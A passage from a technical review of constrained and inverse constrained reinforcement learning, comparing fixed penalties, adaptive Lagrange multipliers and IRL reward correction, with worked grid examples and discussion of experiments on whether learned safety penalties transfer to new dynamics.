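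In the paper's main example, an agent has to monitor two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each, and should otherwise be in a base area between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available actions by coin toss solves the problem. Suppose a designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in the base and a weighted reward for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the base, which is the most it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. The optimal multipliers are both exactly 1, but with those weights every policy earns the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no information about how to behave.

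Fixed weights have a further problem when the agent cannot mix policies. If the agent in the grid had to commit to a single route, a budget of 0.2 would force it to take the detour, for a return of 7.29. The lowest value of the dual function would still be 7.632, so strong duality would fail. Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure when minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. If the weight on sin x is below 1, the penalised objective has its minimum at π/2, which breaks the limit, and if the weight is above 1, the minimum moves to 0, which is stricter than necessary. No weight gives the correct answer, which is the point where sin x equals the limit.

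When an agent can mix policies over time, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adjusting the multiplier λ while the agent acts. They treat λ as part of the state and train a policy that gives the best action for every value of λ. During use, λ rises whenever the agent violates a constraint and falls whenever it does better than the constraint requires. They prove that the agent then meets its constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward is close to the best possible, with a shortfall proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with slack.

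With this method, the agent on the source grid would repeat the task many times and adjust λ after each attempt by 0.5 × (cost − 0.2), so a shortcut raises λ by 0.4 and a detour lowers it by 0.1. The agent takes the shortcut whenever λ is below 1.71, so λ stays near that value and the agent settles into one shortcut for every four detours. If the detour then becomes slow, and the agent knows the best route for each λ under the new dynamics, it takes about five shortcuts in a row while λ climbs past 3.52, then returns to one shortcut in every five attempts. The agent stays within the budget on average over many attempts but exceeds it while λ is rising to the new level.

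Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related method on new tasks. Their agent is a neural network that adapts using its record of earlier episodes, without further training. They added a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, starting it at zero and updating it after each episode. The test tasks moved the goals and hazards or changed a hidden speed limit.

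The adaptive multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments and the average cost in four, compared with the same agent with its multiplier held at zero. In the fifth, which uses the simulated robot Ant, the agent exceeded its budget less often but by more when it did, and average cost rose. This may be because the network predicts only the immediate cost of an action and so cannot account for later costs. Kwon and colleagues also prove that, for a given history, raising the multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action, but they note that this does not guarantee a lower total cost.

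### The effect of entropy

An entropy bonus removes the tie. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider problems in which the designer subtracts a convex function of the occupancy measure from the return. If the function is strictly convex, as it is for an entropy bonus, there is only one optimal occupancy measure. They write Ψ for the safety costs and ξ* for the optimal multipliers, so with a single constraint Ψξ* is the same as λ*c. Their Proposition 3.4 states that, under strict convexity and Slater's condition, the constrained problem with reward r has exactly the same solution as the unconstrained problem with reward

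r − Ψξ*.

Without strict convexity, every solution of the constrained problem also solves the unconstrained problem with the optimal multiplier, but the converse can fail. In one counterexample, there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent may choose the better action at most three-quarters of the time. The optimal multiplier is 1, which reduces both rewards to zero and makes every policy optimal, including those that exceed this limit.

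To see what this means in the grid, suppose the agent chooses its route once, at the start, and receives a bonus equal to the entropy of that choice. If p is the probability of taking the shortcut, the agent maximises

7.29 + (1.71 − λ)p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

λ = 1.71 + ln[(1 − p)/p].

For p = 0.2 the logarithm is ln 4, about 1.39, so the optimal multiplier is 3.10. With this multiplier the agent takes the shortcut exactly 20% of the time, and there is no tie to break. In any other environment where the shortcut always enters h, the correct multiplier is the gap between the two routes plus ln 4, provided the budget still restricts the agent.

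| Dynamics | Gap between routes | Optimal multiplier | Shortcuts with weight 3.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.71 | 3.10 | 20% |
| Slow detour | 3.52 | 4.91 | 60% |
| Slow exit from h | 0.89 | 2.28 | 10% |

An agent that keeps the weight of 3.10 when the detour becomes slow takes the shortcut about 60% of the time, three times the budget. With the slow exit, it takes the shortcut only half as often as the budget allows. Without entropy, the agent switched completely from one route to the other. Entropy makes these errors smaller but does not remove them. Proposition 3.4 holds in each environment, but with a different ξ*.

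The smoother response also depends on the agent finding a new policy for each multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the policy stays fixed while the multiplier changes, the best multiplier jumps from zero to the highest permitted value as soon as the policy's cost exceeds the budget. Entropy does not prevent this jump. When an agent enters a new environment, the cost of its old policy therefore shows whether to raise or lower the multiplier, but not by how much.

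Entropy also makes the optimal multiplier grow without limit as the budget approaches zero. In the source grid, it is 6.31 for a budget of 0.01 and 8.62 for a budget of 0.001. No finite penalty keeps an entropy-regularised agent out of h entirely, so the hard constraint has no optimal multiplier, whereas without entropy it had a range of them.

For positive budgets, Proposition 3.4 suggests that if an expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward r − Ψξ*, a learner could ignore the constraint and infer that reward by ordinary IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a reward inferred this way may not generalise to other dynamics or budgets, and they examine this problem further in a theorem on transfer.

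## The claim that inferring a constraint is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Proposition 3.4 turns a known constraint into a change of reward. In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues argued that when an expert's constraint is unknown, a learner can infer it by ordinary IRL, as a reward correction term. This term is a learned addition to the known reward that makes the expert's policy optimal without any constraint.

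Hugessen and colleagues had in mind replacing existing controllers, such as the mix of software and human judgement that runs a power network. The operators may not be efficient, but they follow unwritten safety rules. An agent that imitated them could rarely outperform them, and one that learned from reward alone would ignore the rules. The researchers therefore wanted to learn only the safety rules from the operators' records and leave the rest to reinforcement learning.

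### Removing the multiplier

They begin with the three nested searches of Kim and colleagues:

Opt₃ = max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ].

Their simplified version has no λ:

Opt₂ = max over c, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c) ].

The bracket is the expert's score minus the learner's under the penalised reward. The learner can always copy the expert, so its best policy makes this difference zero or negative. The difference is zero only if no policy scores higher than the expert's, so both searches are for a cost that makes the expert optimal. In the grid, with a penalty of k for entering h, the difference is 7.29 − max(9 − k, 7.29). This is −1.71 without a penalty, −0.71 at k = 1, and zero for k ≥ 1.71.

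Theorem 4.1 states that Opt₃ and Opt₂ are equal if the class of cost functions is closed under multiplication by non-negative numbers. In other words, if the class contains c, it must also contain 2c, 0.1c and every other non-negative multiple. The proof has two steps:

1. Opt₃ is at least as large as Opt₂, because the three-level search can always choose λ = 1, which turns it into the two-level search.
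2. Opt₂ is at least as large as Opt₃, because for any c and λ in the three-level search, the two-level search can choose the single function λc. The class contains this function by assumption, and it gives the same lead.

The theorem assumes a convex cone, but these steps use only the scaling property. They do not depend on the form of the rewards or the dynamics, and they would still hold if the learner received an entropy bonus.

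The same substitution matches the solutions of the two searches, so a cost of 1 on h with a multiplier of 2 in the three-level search corresponds to a cost of 2 on h in the two-level search. If the expert instead takes the shortcut one time in five, its penalised return is 7.632 − 0.2k, and the lead reaches zero only at k = 1.71. The learned cost then equals the optimal multiplier for the source and leaves the same tie between the two routes.

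### From two searches to inverse reinforcement learning

Hugessen and colleagues write IRL as a game with the policy search on the outside:

min over π, sup over f of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ],

where f ranges over a class of reward functions and "sup" is the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there is one. In their two-level problem, the policy search is on the inside. The order can matter, because the inner choice can depend on the outer one.

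The rest of Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the order does not affect the optimal value. Each state-action pair has a list of d features between 0 and 1, and every reward or cost is a weighted sum of those features. The class allows every possible list of weights, so it is a vector space. A policy's return is the sum of its expected discounted feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. In the grid, a feature that equals 1 on the move into the goal has a total of 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.729 for the detour. A weight of 10 gives the earlier returns of 9 and 7.29.

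The expert's lead is linear in the feature totals when the weights are fixed, and linear in the weights, apart from a constant, when the totals are fixed. For such a function, Sion's minimax theorem lets the two searches swap order if both sets are convex and one is also compact (for lists of numbers, closed and bounded). The set of weights is convex, and the set of feature totals has to be both convex and compact. The paper derives these two properties by considering each feature separately, which is not enough, because a policy determines all the totals at once. The set of feature totals is still convex and compact in a finite problem if the learner can use any randomised policy, because feature totals are linear in the occupancy measure.

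A vector space also contains the negative of each of its members, so a "cost" can be a bonus. The known reward r is in the class too, so subtracting r from every member gives the same class again. The learned term can therefore cancel the known reward. In the grid, a cost of 10 for entering the goal makes every policy worth zero, so the expert is optimal and the lead is zero. This cost is never negative, so it also solves the version with ordinary costs, with or without λ. The equivalence does not help the learner choose the hazard over such useless explanations.

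The theorem also claims that any solution of the IRL problem solves the ICRL problem, which is true only for a strict meaning of "solution". If the learner's feature totals differ from the expert's, some choice of weights makes the lead arbitrarily large. The learner's best policy therefore matches the expert's totals exactly, and the lead is then zero for every cost, including a cost of zero everywhere. But zero cost does not solve the ICRL problem in the grid, because the learner would then go through h. The claim holds for the optimal values, and for a policy and cost that are each a best choice given the other.

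### What the theorem requires and what it proves

Many ICRL methods use a class of costs that is not closed under scaling. Anwar and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier, whose output lies between 0 and 1. In the grid, a cost of at most 1 on h leaves the shortcut worth at least 8, so the best lead without a multiplier is −0.71, whereas a multiplier of 2 brings it to zero. The classifier could make up the difference only by also assigning a cost to the harmless move from h to the goal, which would lower the shortcut's value to 7.1. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up post about the method, therefore rules out bounded output functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

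Hugessen and colleagues' simplest algorithm breaks the condition by clipping the learned cost to between 0 and 20. They acknowledge this but argue that the limit should matter little, because the algorithm also rescales the rewards, which should make large costs unnecessary. In the grid it would not matter, since a cost of 2 is enough. Their improved algorithm puts no upper limit on the cost. They concede that an unbounded class loses the guarantees that Kim and colleagues proved for their game, but note that these guarantees often fail for large neural networks.

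Their experiments use maximum-entropy IRL, in which no finite cost keeps the learner out of h entirely. A higher cost therefore always fits a safe expert a little better, so the size of the learned cost depends partly on when training stops and on any limits the designer places on the network.

The result is also limited because the objective contains only one environment. Both returns in the bracket are averages under the source dynamics P, so the learned cost absorbs the multiplier for P. The theorem proves that, for one expert with one known reward in one environment, searching for a cost alone reaches the same optimum as searching for a cost and a multiplier. It does not prove that a learner who keeps the resulting penalty will behave like one who keeps the constraint when P′ replaces P. Hugessen and colleagues do not claim this, and for new tasks they propose using the learned function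 as a constraint with a new multiplier.

The theorem also does not imply that two algorithms will find matching costs. The paper describes the function learned by IRL as equal to the one from ICRL up to a constant factor, which is true of the sets of solutions. But each set contains many different costs, so one algorithm might put the cost on h while the other puts it on everything outside the detour. The theorem does not address how much data each approach needs, which Yue and colleagues compared in 2025.

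### Experiments on five simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested whether a learner does better by searching for λ separately or by letting the cost absorb it. They used five tasks from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. Each task limits the robot's horizontal position and gives it an incentive to break that limit. Half Cheetah, for example, earns reward for distance covered and can run more easily backwards, towards the forbidden region. The pendulum earns more reward on the left but must not go too far left. The demonstrations came from agents that Liu and colleagues had trained with the true constraint.

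The comparison included two existing methods:

- MECL is the benchmark's version of the method by Anwar and colleagues. It learns a classifier and adjusts a multiplier.
- GACL has no multiplier. It trains a classifier ζ that is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones, and adds log ζ to the reward. Although ζ is bounded, the penalty −log ζ can take any non-negative value, so GACL was already close to the two-level search.

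Hugessen and colleagues called their clipped version IRL-Base. IRL-Plus replaces the clipping with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared cost of the expert's behaviour, since a safe expert should incur no cost. The penalty also discourages useless explanations, such as a cost on the goal. IRL-Plus estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, called critics, and resets the last layer of the cost critic from time to time so that its estimates can adjust as the learned cost changes.

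They trained each version for 5 million steps with five random seeds and averaged the results of the last 50 test episodes. Feasible reward is what the agent earns before its first violation, and the violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. They compared the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target score) across the five tasks.

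| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Base against GACL | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| IRL-Plus against MECL | Significantly higher on all four statistics | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Plus against GACL | Significantly higher, except for the median | Significantly lower, except for the median |

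The results for single tasks were less clear. In three of the five tasks, at least one of the new versions earned clearly more feasible reward than MECL at a similar violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures.

L2 regularisation accounted for most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus. It significantly raised feasible reward on three of the four statistics, with the largest gain in Walker, while violations rose slightly but not significantly. Separate critics and resets did not help on their own, but together they gave a slight further gain, mainly in Inverted Pendulum and Half Cheetah.

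Liu and colleagues had reported that methods with a multiplier handled flawed demonstrations better than IRL methods did. Hugessen and colleagues therefore repeated the Half Cheetah test with data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. GACL earned no feasible reward at any level. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at all three levels, though the difference was significant only at 20%, and both methods kept violations near zero. This result comes from only one robot, and it is surprising because L2 regularisation relies on the expert being safe.

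These experiments do not isolate the effect of removing λ because the algorithm used to train the policy also changed, from proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in MECL and GACL to soft actor-critic (SAC) in the new versions. Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the multiplier method with SAC to remove this difference, but none of the six combinations of learning rates they tried worked consistently across the five tasks. Their version left out some of the techniques that Kim and colleagues used to make a similar method converge. Hugessen and colleagues concluded that IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is always better, and named the large differences between runs as a priority for future work.

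Regardless of this comparison, their method needs less tuning. They tuned only the cost function's learning rate, choosing between two values for each task, whereas the earlier methods needed many environment-specific settings.

None of the experiments tested transfer, because the agents were trained and tested in the environment that the demonstrations came from. Both measures also describe the final policy rather than the learned cost. A low violation rate shows that the cost was large enough in that environment, but not how far it was above the exactness threshold, and so not how much the dynamics could change before the cost became too small.

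### A small car on a real track

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a test in Duckietown, a miniature road system for small robot cars. The learner knew the reward for speed and had to infer from demonstrations that it should stay in the right-hand lane. The test included three other agents: one trained on speed alone, one on a reward designed by people, and one by IRL without any known reward. Each trained in simulation for 4 million steps with three seeds.

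The agents trained with the human-designed reward and with full IRL mostly kept to the lane but hardly moved. The agent trained with the inferred correction drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as the agent trained on speed alone. It still left the lane more often than the two slow agents, so the correction improved the balance between speed and lane-keeping but did not enforce a hard constraint.

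The best version then drove a real car around a loop for a few laps, although its training had included no special preparation for the change. This was a change of dynamics, because real cars and floors do not behave exactly like simulated ones. But the test reused the finished policy instead of training a new one on the learned cost under the new dynamics, so the result does not show whether the cost would have been large enough there.

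### Later methods

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already added a learned penalty to known rewards as a baseline, with one penalty shared by several tasks. Since 2024, some researchers have continued to infer constraints with a constrained problem in the inner loop. *ILCL* (2025) infers logical rules, which a trajectory either satisfies or breaks, and still learns a multiplier to enforce them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's. Yes-or-no rules and bounded classifiers are not closed under scaling, so Theorem 4.1 does not justify dropping the multiplier for them.

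Other methods use IRL for only part of the problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) considers experts who have different preferences but obey the same hard constraints. Its method uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer each group's preferences and a search like that of Scobee and Sastry to build a separate list of forbidden states. In one small grid, some simulated experts preferred grass and others rocks, but all had to avoid water. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, the method recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, along with several harmless cells that no expert had visited. The inferred preferences also gave water a negative weight, so the method represented the avoidance of water as both a penalty and a constraint.

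Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) go further than Hugessen and colleagues in merging reward and safety. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates a single value for each action instead of learning a separate constraint. This value includes the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in other states. The penalty is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a state belongs with the demonstrations, much as in GACL. The algorithm also discourages values in unfamiliar states from rising above those of the most similar demonstrated state.

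On four simulated navigation and pushing tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each, SafeQIL reduced safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety. It also had lower average costs than the method of Anwar and colleagues on every task. VICRL, a method from Liu and colleagues that estimates a range of possible constraints, had still lower costs on three of the four tasks, but on two of those it earned far less reward. The human demonstrators had no safety costs, which no algorithm matched. These results suggest that a learner can do without an explicit constraint in the source. However, a combined value includes the rewards and penalties the agent expects later, which depend on P.

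Zhang, Chou and Chiu's *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) took the opposite approach and learned an explicit boundary between safe and unsafe states. Hugessen and colleagues had hoped their reduction would let researchers infer constraints from stored data with existing offline IRL methods. Zhang and colleagues also avoid new exploration, but they don't use that reduction, and they mention Hugessen and colleagues' 2024 paper only among methods that learn by acting in the environment.

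Their method first learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's data. It then makes small changes to the expert's actions and keeps those it predicts would have earned more reward. If the expert is optimal and the predictions are correct, each of these alternatives must break the constraint somewhere, however small its gain in reward. In the grid, the model would predict a return of 9 for the shortcut, so something along it must be forbidden.

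Zhang and colleagues also checked the learned boundary, which the 2024 experiments did not do. On four simulated mazes, the area that was unsafe under both the learned and the true boundary averaged 71% of the area that was unsafe under either. The average was 43% for ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that had also received unsafe data. On five robot tasks, they trained new policies from stored data, leaving out every step that the learned boundary marked as unsafe. These policies had between 35% and 97% fewer violations than those from ICSDICE. IQ-Learn, an IRL method, earned very little reward on several of the tasks, but it learned by imitation rather than by correcting a known reward, so its low reward is not evidence against Theorem 4.1.

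## The reply that a fixed penalty becomes unsafe in a new environment

Hugessen and colleagues left open whether a learned penalty would keep an agent safe in a new environment. In 2025, Yue and colleagues concluded that a learner needs fewer samples to infer a penalty than a constraint, but that an agent may break the original constraint if it uses the penalty in an environment with different rewards or dynamics.

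### Reward correction and its lower sample bound

Yue and colleagues call Hugessen and colleagues' method "inverse reward correction". Let Δr be the correction term, and let Q(s,a) be the return under r + Δr from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. A correction term is feasible if, in every state, no action has a higher Q(s,a) than the expert's action. In the grid, any penalty of at least 1.71 for entering h is feasible, and so is a large enough bonus for taking the detour.

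Since many terms are feasible, Yue and colleagues ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set of them. The estimate is good if every term in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and the other way round. The learner may query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and an example of what the expert does in that state. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

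4γ²R²SA / [ (1 − γ)⁴ δ² ] for reward correction, and

γ²σ²SA / [ (1 − γ)⁶ δ² ] for ICRL.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the highest possible reward, and δ is the error the designer will accept. The second bound comes from an earlier paper, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024). Ignoring the difference between 2R and σ, it is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when the discount factor γ is 0.7 and 100 when it is 0.9.

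The extra factor arises because an ICRL learner must identify which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since only those actions need a cost. That calculation covers many steps, and errors in the estimated dynamics accumulate over them. The quantity σ grows as the smallest difference in reward between the expert's action and another shrinks. A constraint that reduces the expert's reward only slightly is therefore harder to infer.

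Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of samples a learner needs, and the 2024 paper leaves lower bounds to future work. The accepted error δ is an error in reward in the first formula and in cost in the second, so the same value may not mean the same accuracy. The claim that reward correction learns faster therefore depends partly on experiments, where it reached safe behaviour sooner in the source environment.

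### What a hard constraint guarantees after transfer

For each environment, Yue and colleagues define a constraint-violating region, which contains every action that would earn more reward than the expert's action in the same state. According to Lemma 5.2, under a hard constraint, any cost function that ICRL infers in the source will stop an agent in the target from taking an action that is in both environments' regions. In the grid, the shortcut's first move is in both regions whenever the shortcut is still worth more than the detour in the target.

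The proof first shows that an action in the overlap must have a positive inferred cost. It then shows that a policy that takes such an action with any nonzero probability exceeds a budget of zero. The second step does not depend on the size of the cost or the reward, so a ban can remain safe under changes that make a fixed penalty unsafe.

The first step, however, does not follow from the paper's definition of a feasible cost. The definition requires an action that earns more than the expert's to have a positive cost advantage, which means that taking the action and then following the expert leads to a higher total cost than following the expert from the start. The extra cost can therefore come later than the action itself.

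For example, a learner in the grid could put a cost of 1 on the move from h to the goal and no cost on the move into h. This explains the expert's behaviour in the source, where the shortcut has a discounted cost of 0.9 and the detour has none. Suppose h has a wall on one side in the source, and an agent that pushes against it stays in h. In the target the wall is gone, and the same push takes the agent to the goal. The agent can now enter h and leave sideways without incurring the inferred cost. It breaks the true constraint by an action in the overlap, so the lemma fails for this cost function.

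The 2024 paper by Yue and colleagues contains a condition that closes the gap. Its general formula for a feasible cost is

c(s,a) = ζ(s,a) g(s,a) + V_c(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_c(s′),

where g(s,a) is the reward that the action gains over the expert's, ζ is a non-negative weight, V_c(s) is the expected future cost from state s, and the sum runs over next states s′. For hard constraints, the paper sets V_c to zero everywhere. Only the first term is left, so the cost falls on the tempting action itself, and the proof of Lemma 5.2 works. The 2025 paper repeats the general formula but not this condition, so the lemma is true of a narrower class of cost functions than its wording suggests.

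Even then, the lemma covers only dangers that offered the expert more reward. If a forbidden cell was never on a profitable route in the source, the learner misses it, and the agent may enter it in a target where it becomes profitable. For this reason, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones in two of the four small grids in the 2024 paper. The lemma also does not guarantee useful behaviour, since a cost function that forbids every departure from the expert's path satisfies it. Yue and colleagues treat the loss of reward separately, in their Theorem 5.7.

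### When a correction term fails

Theorem 5.3 gives the conditions under which an agent with a transferred correction term chooses a forbidden action. Let Q′ be the corrected values in the target, where the agent follows the target's own expert after its first action. Let a_C be the forbidden action and a any other action in the same state. The correction term fails if, for every such a,

[ Q′(a_C) − Q(a_C) ] − [ Q′(a) − Q(a) ] > Q(a) − Q(a_C).

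The left-hand side is how much more the forbidden action gained than a did in the move from the source to the target. The right-hand side is a's lead over the forbidden action in the source. Rearranging gives Q′(a_C) > Q′(a), so the theorem means that the penalty fails when the forbidden action becomes the most valuable one.

The proof is more informative, because it splits the change in value into three parts:

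Q′ − Q = (I − γP′π′)⁻¹ [ (r′ − r) + γ(P′ − P)π′Q + γP(π′ − π)Q ].

Here π and π′ are the experts' policies in the source and target environments. The first term in the bracket is the change in reward. The second is the change in dynamics, which compares the states that an action leads to in the two environments. The third is the change in what the expert does next. The inverse matrix in front sums these effects over all later steps, with discounting, under the target's dynamics.

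In the running example, a penalty of 2 gives the detour a lead of 0.29 in the source. The expert takes the detour in every row of the table below, so the third term is zero.

| Change in the target | Change in shortcut's value | Change in detour's value | Shortcut's relative gain | Penalty of 2 still works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detour | 0 | −1.81 | 1.81 | No |
| Goal reward of 20 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 | No |
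| Both | 9 | 3.66 | 5.34 | No |
| Fast detour | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 | Yes |

In the first row, the changed dynamics alone make the penalty fail, which agrees with the rise in the exactness threshold from 1.71 to 3.52. The third row shows that the parts are not fully independent, because the size of the "reward" part also depends on the new dynamics. The extra reward of 10 at the goal adds 7.29 to the detour's value if the detour reaches the goal in four moves, but only 5.48 if the detour is slow.

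For a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues split the expected cost in the same way, but without a reward term, because a cost function does not contain the reward. Accordingly, a table on their poster lists changes in both reward and dynamics as threats to a correction term, but only changes in dynamics as a threat to an inferred cost. This slightly understates the risk to the inferred cost, because the third term remains and a new reward can change what the target's expert does, which can change the expected cost. Yue and colleagues are more careful in their formal guarantee for soft constraints, which requires that the dynamics stay the same and that the policies that were optimal in the source remain optimal in the target.

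### A grid in which the reward also changes

Yue and colleagues illustrate the theorem on a grid two cells wide and five cells high, with a discount factor of 0.7. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 10 for reaching the top-left corner. A forbidden cell lies halfway up the left-hand column. One cell above the start, the agent chooses whether to go straight up through the forbidden cell or step right and go around it.

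Going up reaches the goal in three moves and is worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9. Going around takes five moves and is worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.401. The exactness threshold is the difference between the two values, about 2.5. The learner's correction term is a penalty of 3, which lowers the value of going up to 1.9, so the agent goes around.

In the target environment, the goal reward is 20 and four cells become unreliable, with a randomness of 0.3. Three are at the decision point or in the right-hand column, just beside the decision point and near the top. The fourth is the top-right corner. Going up is now worth 6.8 and going around is worth 4.046, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

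This example does not isolate the effect of the dynamics. If the goal reward doubles and every move remains reliable, going up is worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 and going around is worth 4.802, so the penalty fails even without the new randomness. If the reward stays at 10 and only the randomness is new, going around is worth about 1.96, still slightly more than the 1.9 for going up, assuming that an unreliable cell replaces the agent's move with a random one 30% of the time.

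| Target environment | Up, through the forbidden cell | Around it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, for comparison | 1.9 | 2.401 | Around |
| Double reward and randomness | 6.8 | 4.046 | Up |
| Double reward only | 6.8 | 4.802 | Up |
| Randomness only | 1.9 | 1.96 | Around |
| Longer way around only | 1.9 | 1.681 | Up |

The last row, which is not in the paper, shows a slightly different change that would have isolated the effect of the dynamics. If the way around took one more move, its value would fall to 10 × 0.7⁵ = 1.681, and the penalty of 3 would fail with no change in reward.

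Reward has such a strong effect here because the goal is the only source of reward. Doubling the goal reward doubles every policy's return before penalties. This raises the exactness threshold from about 2.5 to 5, so a penalty of 3 is no longer large enough.

A simpler example appears in Liu and colleagues' survey of ICRL, published in a journal in January 2025. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a state that the expert avoids. The second-shortest path earns 9. A learner can explain the expert's choice with a constraint that forbids the state, or with a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, where η is positive. In a new environment, the shortest path still earns 10, but the second earns only 9 − 2η. The penalty lowers the shortest path's value to 9 − η, so an agent with the penalty still takes that path, while an agent with the constraint does not. If η is 0.5, the two paths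 are worth 8.5 and 8 to the agent with the penalty.

Liu and colleagues write that the effect of a penalty depends on both the reward and the dynamics, but in their example only the reward function changes and the paths stay the same. An optimal agent compares total returns, so it would make the same choice if the second path had instead become slower and discounting had reduced its return by the same amount. The example therefore supports the claim about dynamics by analogy.

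### Experiments on transfer

Yue and colleagues also tested both methods on four 7×7 grids, where the agent could move in eight directions and incurred a cost of 1 on entering a forbidden cell. In the source environments, a random action replaced the agent's choice 5% of the time, and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the target environments, the rate of random actions rose to 10%, and the rewards for reaching the goal were 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively. They ran each test with three random seeds.

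In the source environments, the agents with a correction term reached the expert's reward and cost sooner than the agents with an inferred constraint (ICRL). In the target environments, the agents with a correction term kept entering forbidden cells, while the ICRL agents' costs fell to zero and their rewards approached the expert's. The ICRL agents could also raise their multiplier while training in the target environment, whereas the correction term stayed fixed.

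The difference in safety is clear, but the change in reward was much larger than the change in randomness. Multiplying the goal reward by 7 has the same effect on an agent's choices as dividing its penalty by 7. The correction terms in the paper's plots were less than about 0.6 in size, against a goal reward of 1 in the source, so a sevenfold increase in that reward could easily outweigh them. The paper reports no run in which only the randomness changed.

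A further test did change one thing at a time, but that was the reward. On the first grid, with a small positive budget of 0.015, Yue and colleagues increased the goal reward in steps:

| Goal reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| ICRL | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

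A goal reward of 1.6 is equivalent to dividing the penalty by 1.6, so these results imply that the learned penalty must have been between 1.4 and 1.6 times the smallest adequate one. New dynamics would have to raise the required penalty by a similar proportion to make the agent unsafe. In the running example, the slow detour roughly doubled the required penalty. The paper includes one case in which only the dynamics change, but it concerns the inferred cost, which also fails there.

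The last experiment used Half Cheetah, one of the simulated robots from the 2024 tests. Yue and colleagues compared Anwar and colleagues' ICRL with Hugessen and colleagues' IRL-Base. In the target environment, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added random noise to the robot's observations. IRL-Base reached zero violations sooner in the source environment but did not prevent violations in the target, where ICRL was safer. This test also used three seeds.

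A 10% rise in reward is small, so the noise may have contributed to the failure. But the noise worsens the robot's information about its own position without changing the transition dynamics, so its body responds to each action as before. The noise could also have distorted the learned penalty itself, if the network that calculates it received the noisy observations. We cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

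So none of these experiments measures what happens to a fixed penalty when only the transition dynamics change. The evidence in this work for that case is Theorem 5.3, which allows the reward to stay the same. The theorem is sound, and the slow detour is a concrete example of it. We don't yet know how often realistic changes in dynamics are large enough to exhaust the slack in a learned penalty. The results also apply only if the agent keeps the penalty unchanged.

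### Whether the expert was obeying a constraint

A more basic objection to calling these policies unsafe is that the expert may never have obeyed a constraint. Suppose one driver takes a longer route every day to avoid a toll road, and another takes the same route to avoid driving the wrong way down a one-way street. If roadworks block that route, the first driver should pay the toll, but the second still should not drive the wrong way. A learner trained only on the daily route cannot distinguish the two drivers.

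Suppose the expert in the grid counts each entry into h as damage worth 2. This expert takes the detour in the source environment but would go through h when the detour is slow, as a learner with a stored penalty of 2 does. A learner that enforced "never enter h" would earn 5.48 instead of the 7 it could earn by going through h, after subtracting the damage. If the detour were closed, it would earn nothing. For this expert, the penalty transfers correctly and enforcing a constraint would be a mistake.

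Yue and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They argue that any action that would earn more reward than the expert's must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done better by taking it. This follows only if the known reward includes everything the expert values apart from the constraint. An expert who loses 2 on entering h already does as well as possible by taking the detour. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat higher-reward alternatives to an expert's actions as forbidden.

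Yue and colleagues also built this assumption into their experiments by training their experts under a true constraint and counting every excess cost as a failure. If they had trained the experts with a penalty instead and scored each learner by its reward minus that penalty, the agents with a constraint might have scored lower in some target environments.

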